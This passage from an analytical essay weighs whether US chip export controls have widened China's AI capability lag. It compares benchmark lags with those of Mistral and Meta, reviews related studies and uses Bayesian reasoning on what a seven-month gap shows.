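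Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three while Washington tightened the controls, and takes this as evidence against trying to preserve a lead by denying China computing power. The first figure is similar to the peak lag on the ECI in 2024, but the second is well below any ECI lag in 2026 and closer to the lags on Artificial Analysis' index. Part of the reported narrowing may therefore come from switching measures.

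### Other causes in the same years

The first rule initially took little computing power away from Chinese developers, who could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model, with software and model designs that got more out of weaker chips. It concludes that such efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls created. Tencent's example shows that the rules then in force left a usable substitute on sale, but not how good Hunyuan-Large would have been with H100s.

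Because new chips take months to install and train on, and old ones last for years, a ban might take two years or more to affect a country's best model. This delay makes it too easy to attribute changes in the gap to particular rules. The 14-month peak came 19 months after the first rule, and the rise in late 2025 came two years after the second, so a supporter of the controls could credit each rise to a different rule. But both rises soon reversed, and an opponent could just as easily attribute each fall to a rule.

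Researchers could estimate the delay more precisely if they knew when Chinese data centres began to run short of chips, but public records are too incomplete to show this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database covers only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing performance. The number of Chinese systems added to the database fell in 2021 and 2022 and rose again in 2024. The decline began before the chip controls and was probably due more to secrecy than to a lack of machines, since earlier announcements of Chinese supercomputers had often led to American sanctions.

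Reasoning models raised the pace of American progress from 6 to 14 points a year, so the lag of a Chinese developer that stayed exactly 7 points behind would have fallen from 14 months to six. scaling01 sees a possible second break in the trend in November 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made AI agents much more useful, and notes that neither break came from larger models. Both breaks were unrelated to export rules, but they changed what developers had to copy.

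Distillation spread in the same period. scaling01 tried to date it by looking for when Chinese progress on Artificial Analysis' index sped up unnaturally. Since some point between August and October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster on that index than American ones, despite having less computing power. The comparison covers only Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers. scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate of when distillation took off, because following is easier than leading and developers can train directly for the skills the index tests. On the ECI, China was falling further behind that autumn, so the date when China began catching up depends on the index.

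### Developers who could buy chips freely

Most of the debate compares China with the United States, which has the best developers, the most capital and the most chips. Comparing China with companies that were not in the lead but had access to chips is more informative about the controls. The next table uses Epoch's scores and the same counting method.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Lag | Best Chinese score then |
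|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | September 2023 | 111.1 | Over 9 months | 100.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral, France | December 2023 | 118.0 | 12 months | 117.3 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral, France | February 2024 | 120.9 | 15 months | 117.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, France | July 2024 | 128.3 | 2 months | 125.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, United States | April 2025 | 132.7 | 10 months | 139.3 |
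| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral, France | May 2025 | 134.9 | 11 months | 139.4 |

Mistral matched or led China's best developers until the summer of 2024. Qwen2.5-72B overtook it that September, and by May 2025 Mistral was more than four points behind. The 2025 lags shorten to seven months for Meta and eight for Mistral if we count from the first American model to score higher instead of the last one to score about the same. Both are still at least as long as China's average.

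The scores are rough. Falcon-180B's interval runs from 102 to 128. Epoch gives a single score to the July and November versions of Mistral Large 2, so the July version may have been more than two months behind. Epoch's table has no scores for models from Canada's Cohere.

These developers fell behind despite using more training compute. Falcon-180B used about 15 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen-14B, which came out three weeks later and scored slightly higher. Mistral Large used 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V2, which came out ten weeks later and scored almost five points more. Mistral Large 2 used six times as much as DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and scored eight points more. At the pace of those years, five months of improvement in methods available to everyone would explain at most about six of those eight points.

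A lag of seven months or more is therefore quite normal for a capable developer that faces no chip controls, which makes China's lag weaker evidence that the controls held it back. The comparison also weakens the case that the controls had no effect, because Chinese developers did better than Mistral with much less compute, which suggests that they might have done even better with more.

Neither Mistral nor Meta is a good stand-in for China without export controls. Mistral has far less money than Alibaba, and scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but hasn't seriously tried. Meta has plenty of money and chips, but one company's record depends heavily on its own decisions, whereas China's score is the best of a dozen developers' attempts. If China could buy chips freely, its lag would probably be shorter than either company's, but the comparison can't show by how much.

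Economists often handle such differences by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Mistral's lag grew by nine months between July 2024 and May 2025, while China's shrank by about eight months between May 2024 and May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1. Subtracting one change from the other gives the absurd result that the controls *shortened* China's lag by about 17 months. The method works only if both lags would have changed by the same amount without the controls, and there is no reason to expect that of a French startup and the whole Chinese industry.

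### Studies of the controls' effects

No published study appears to estimate the controls' effect on the capability of Chinese models. The closest research is on software developers and chip companies.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses an event study, which measures how an outcome changes in the weeks around an event. The events are the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The outcome is how many times per week programmers "forked" a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, which means copying it to work on their own version. The study compares projects related to large language models with other projects, and measures each week against the last week before the event.

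The study's design makes it hard to isolate the effect of the controls. The October 2022 rule came eight weeks after the CHIPS Act, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rule, which would have made language-model projects popular with or without the controls. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within seven weeks of the December 2024 rule. The study also infers programmers' locations from the hours when they are active, and much of East and Southeast Asia shares or nearly shares China's time zone. Most importantly, forks show which software attracts programmers but are weak evidence of how good a country's best model is. The study describes its analyses as tracing "observable patterns", which is a weaker claim than measuring an effect.

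*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms. Those firms spent more on research and filed more patents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* concludes that the controls may have made them more competitive.

Thirty companies are a small sample, so a failure to find harm is not strong evidence that there was none. One would also expect companies to spend more on research after losing their foreign suppliers and having to develop replacements, often with state money. A firm can file many patents on ways to do without a machine and still make worse chips than it would have with it. Even if the controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers, they could also have weakened Chinese AI developers by leaving them with slower chips for several years.

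### What a seven-month gap should change

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move somebody who is unsure. Call the controls "effective" if they have made China's lag at least three months longer than it would otherwise be. Then

odds after = odds before × (chance of a seven-month lag if the controls are effective) / (chance of a seven-month lag if they are not).

The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates. Each row starts from an even chance that the controls are effective.

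| Assumption | Chance of the lag if effective | Chance if not | New belief that they are effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such a lag is common either way | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| Without effective controls, China would be level | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Effective controls would keep China years behind | 10% | 40% | 20% |

In the first row, the observation is only 1.25 times as likely if the controls are effective as if they are not, so belief that they are effective rises from 50% to 56%. The same observation would move a supporter from 80% to 83% and an opponent from 20% to 24%, leaving them almost as far apart as before.

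The second and third rows show what each side must assume to draw a strong conclusion from the same lag. Supporters of the controls must assume that China would be unlikely to trail by seven months without effective controls, which is hard to accept given the records of Mistral and Meta. Opponents must assume that effective controls would produce a lag much longer than seven months. That is also doubtful, because controls that added three months to a four-month lag would leave China only seven months behind.

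Repeating the measurement on more Chinese models doesn't help much, because the same talent, money and copied methods lie behind all of them. Someone who treated ten models in a row, each seven months behind, as separate evidence would multiply the ratio of 1.25 to more than nine and wrongly raise an even chance to 90%. Finding China three years behind, or well ahead, would be more informative, because one explanation would then fit much better than the other.

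### More telling observations

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres allows a better comparison, because it affects companies that rent their chips, such as Moonshot and MiniMax, more strongly than those that own more of theirs, such as Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. All of them work in China, can read the same research and can try to distil the same American models. If the companies that rent fall behind those that own, losing access to chips is a likely cause.

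Suppose, again only for illustration, that the renters' lag has a 40% chance of growing at least three months more than the owners' by the end of 2028 if chips matter greatly, and a 10% chance if they don't. An analyst who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that chips matter greatly would raise it to 80% if this happened and lower it to 40% if it didn't. Analysts would still have to allow for other differences between the two groups, because startups may also run out of money or lose staff to larger rivals.

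Moonshot or DeepSeek could provide even better evidence by publishing how their models' scores change with training compute. They already have such data because they train small versions of their models before large ones. If, for example, doubling the compute added 3 points on the ECI, and the controls had halved a developer's compute, the smaller training run would have set the developer back by about two and a half months at the American pace of progress. The full effect could be larger, because this estimate would leave out the experiments that the developer never ran for lack of chips.

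Deliveries of the H200 are a smaller test. Several Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 each in 2026, while others got none. Faster progress at the recipients would suggest that a lack of chips had been holding them back. However, 10,000 chips may be too few to have a visible effect on benchmark scores, and Washington and Beijing did not choose the recipients at random.

### The gap if American developers slowed down

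Like Amodei, tilmanr and Schaeffer want slower AI development, and they want American developers to slow down even if China doesn't agree to do the same. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), they argue that the useful question for that purpose is what the gap would become if American developers slowed down.

The answer depends on the sources of Chinese capability, which tilmanr and Schaeffer divide into two groups. The home-grown sources are domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived sources are smuggled chips, distillation, practice environments that Chinese companies buy to train their models, espionage, returning employees, and Chinese researchers' use of American models in their work. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and would be comparatively easy to reduce.

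An earlier blog post, *America First*, describes a tension between two common claims: that China would overtake the United States if American developers slowed down, and that Chinese models have improved by copying American ones. If the second claim is largely true, a slowdown by American developers would slow Chinese developers too.

An example shows how much the split between home-grown and US-derived progress matters. Suppose China is six months behind and American developers stop improving their models. If all Chinese progress is home-grown and continues at the earlier American pace, China catches up in six months. If half of it is US-derived and Washington cuts off that half on the same day, catching up takes 12 months. If four-fifths is US-derived, it takes 30. Without the cut-off, Chinese developers could keep distilling the American models already on sale until they reached the same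 level. They would have to advance on their own only after that.

Chips matter in this scenario even if they explain little of today's lag. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the developer's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which means that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. An American developer could therefore give up part of its lead, match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety work or for customers. Parrack adds that the lead is illusory if China can distil American models or steal their weights.

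Abu Baker concludes more modestly, from the lag alone, that a slowdown of about a month would not end the US lead. That is probably right on the ECI, but it does not cover a year-long pause. Assessing a pause of that length requires knowing how much of China's capability is home-grown and how much is US-derived, which nobody has yet reliably estimated.

Some of the categories are also hard to separate. Nvidia chips that a Chinese company bought legally are American technology, but they are already in China and would keep working through any slowdown. The list of US-derived sources omits methods that Chinese developers copy from published research. Many of these began as American ideas, but Chinese engineers who understand them can build on them without further help. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so the two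 Chinese companies had to get a great deal from copied or home-grown methods. Whether they could keep advancing if American frontier development paused would depend largely on how much came from each.
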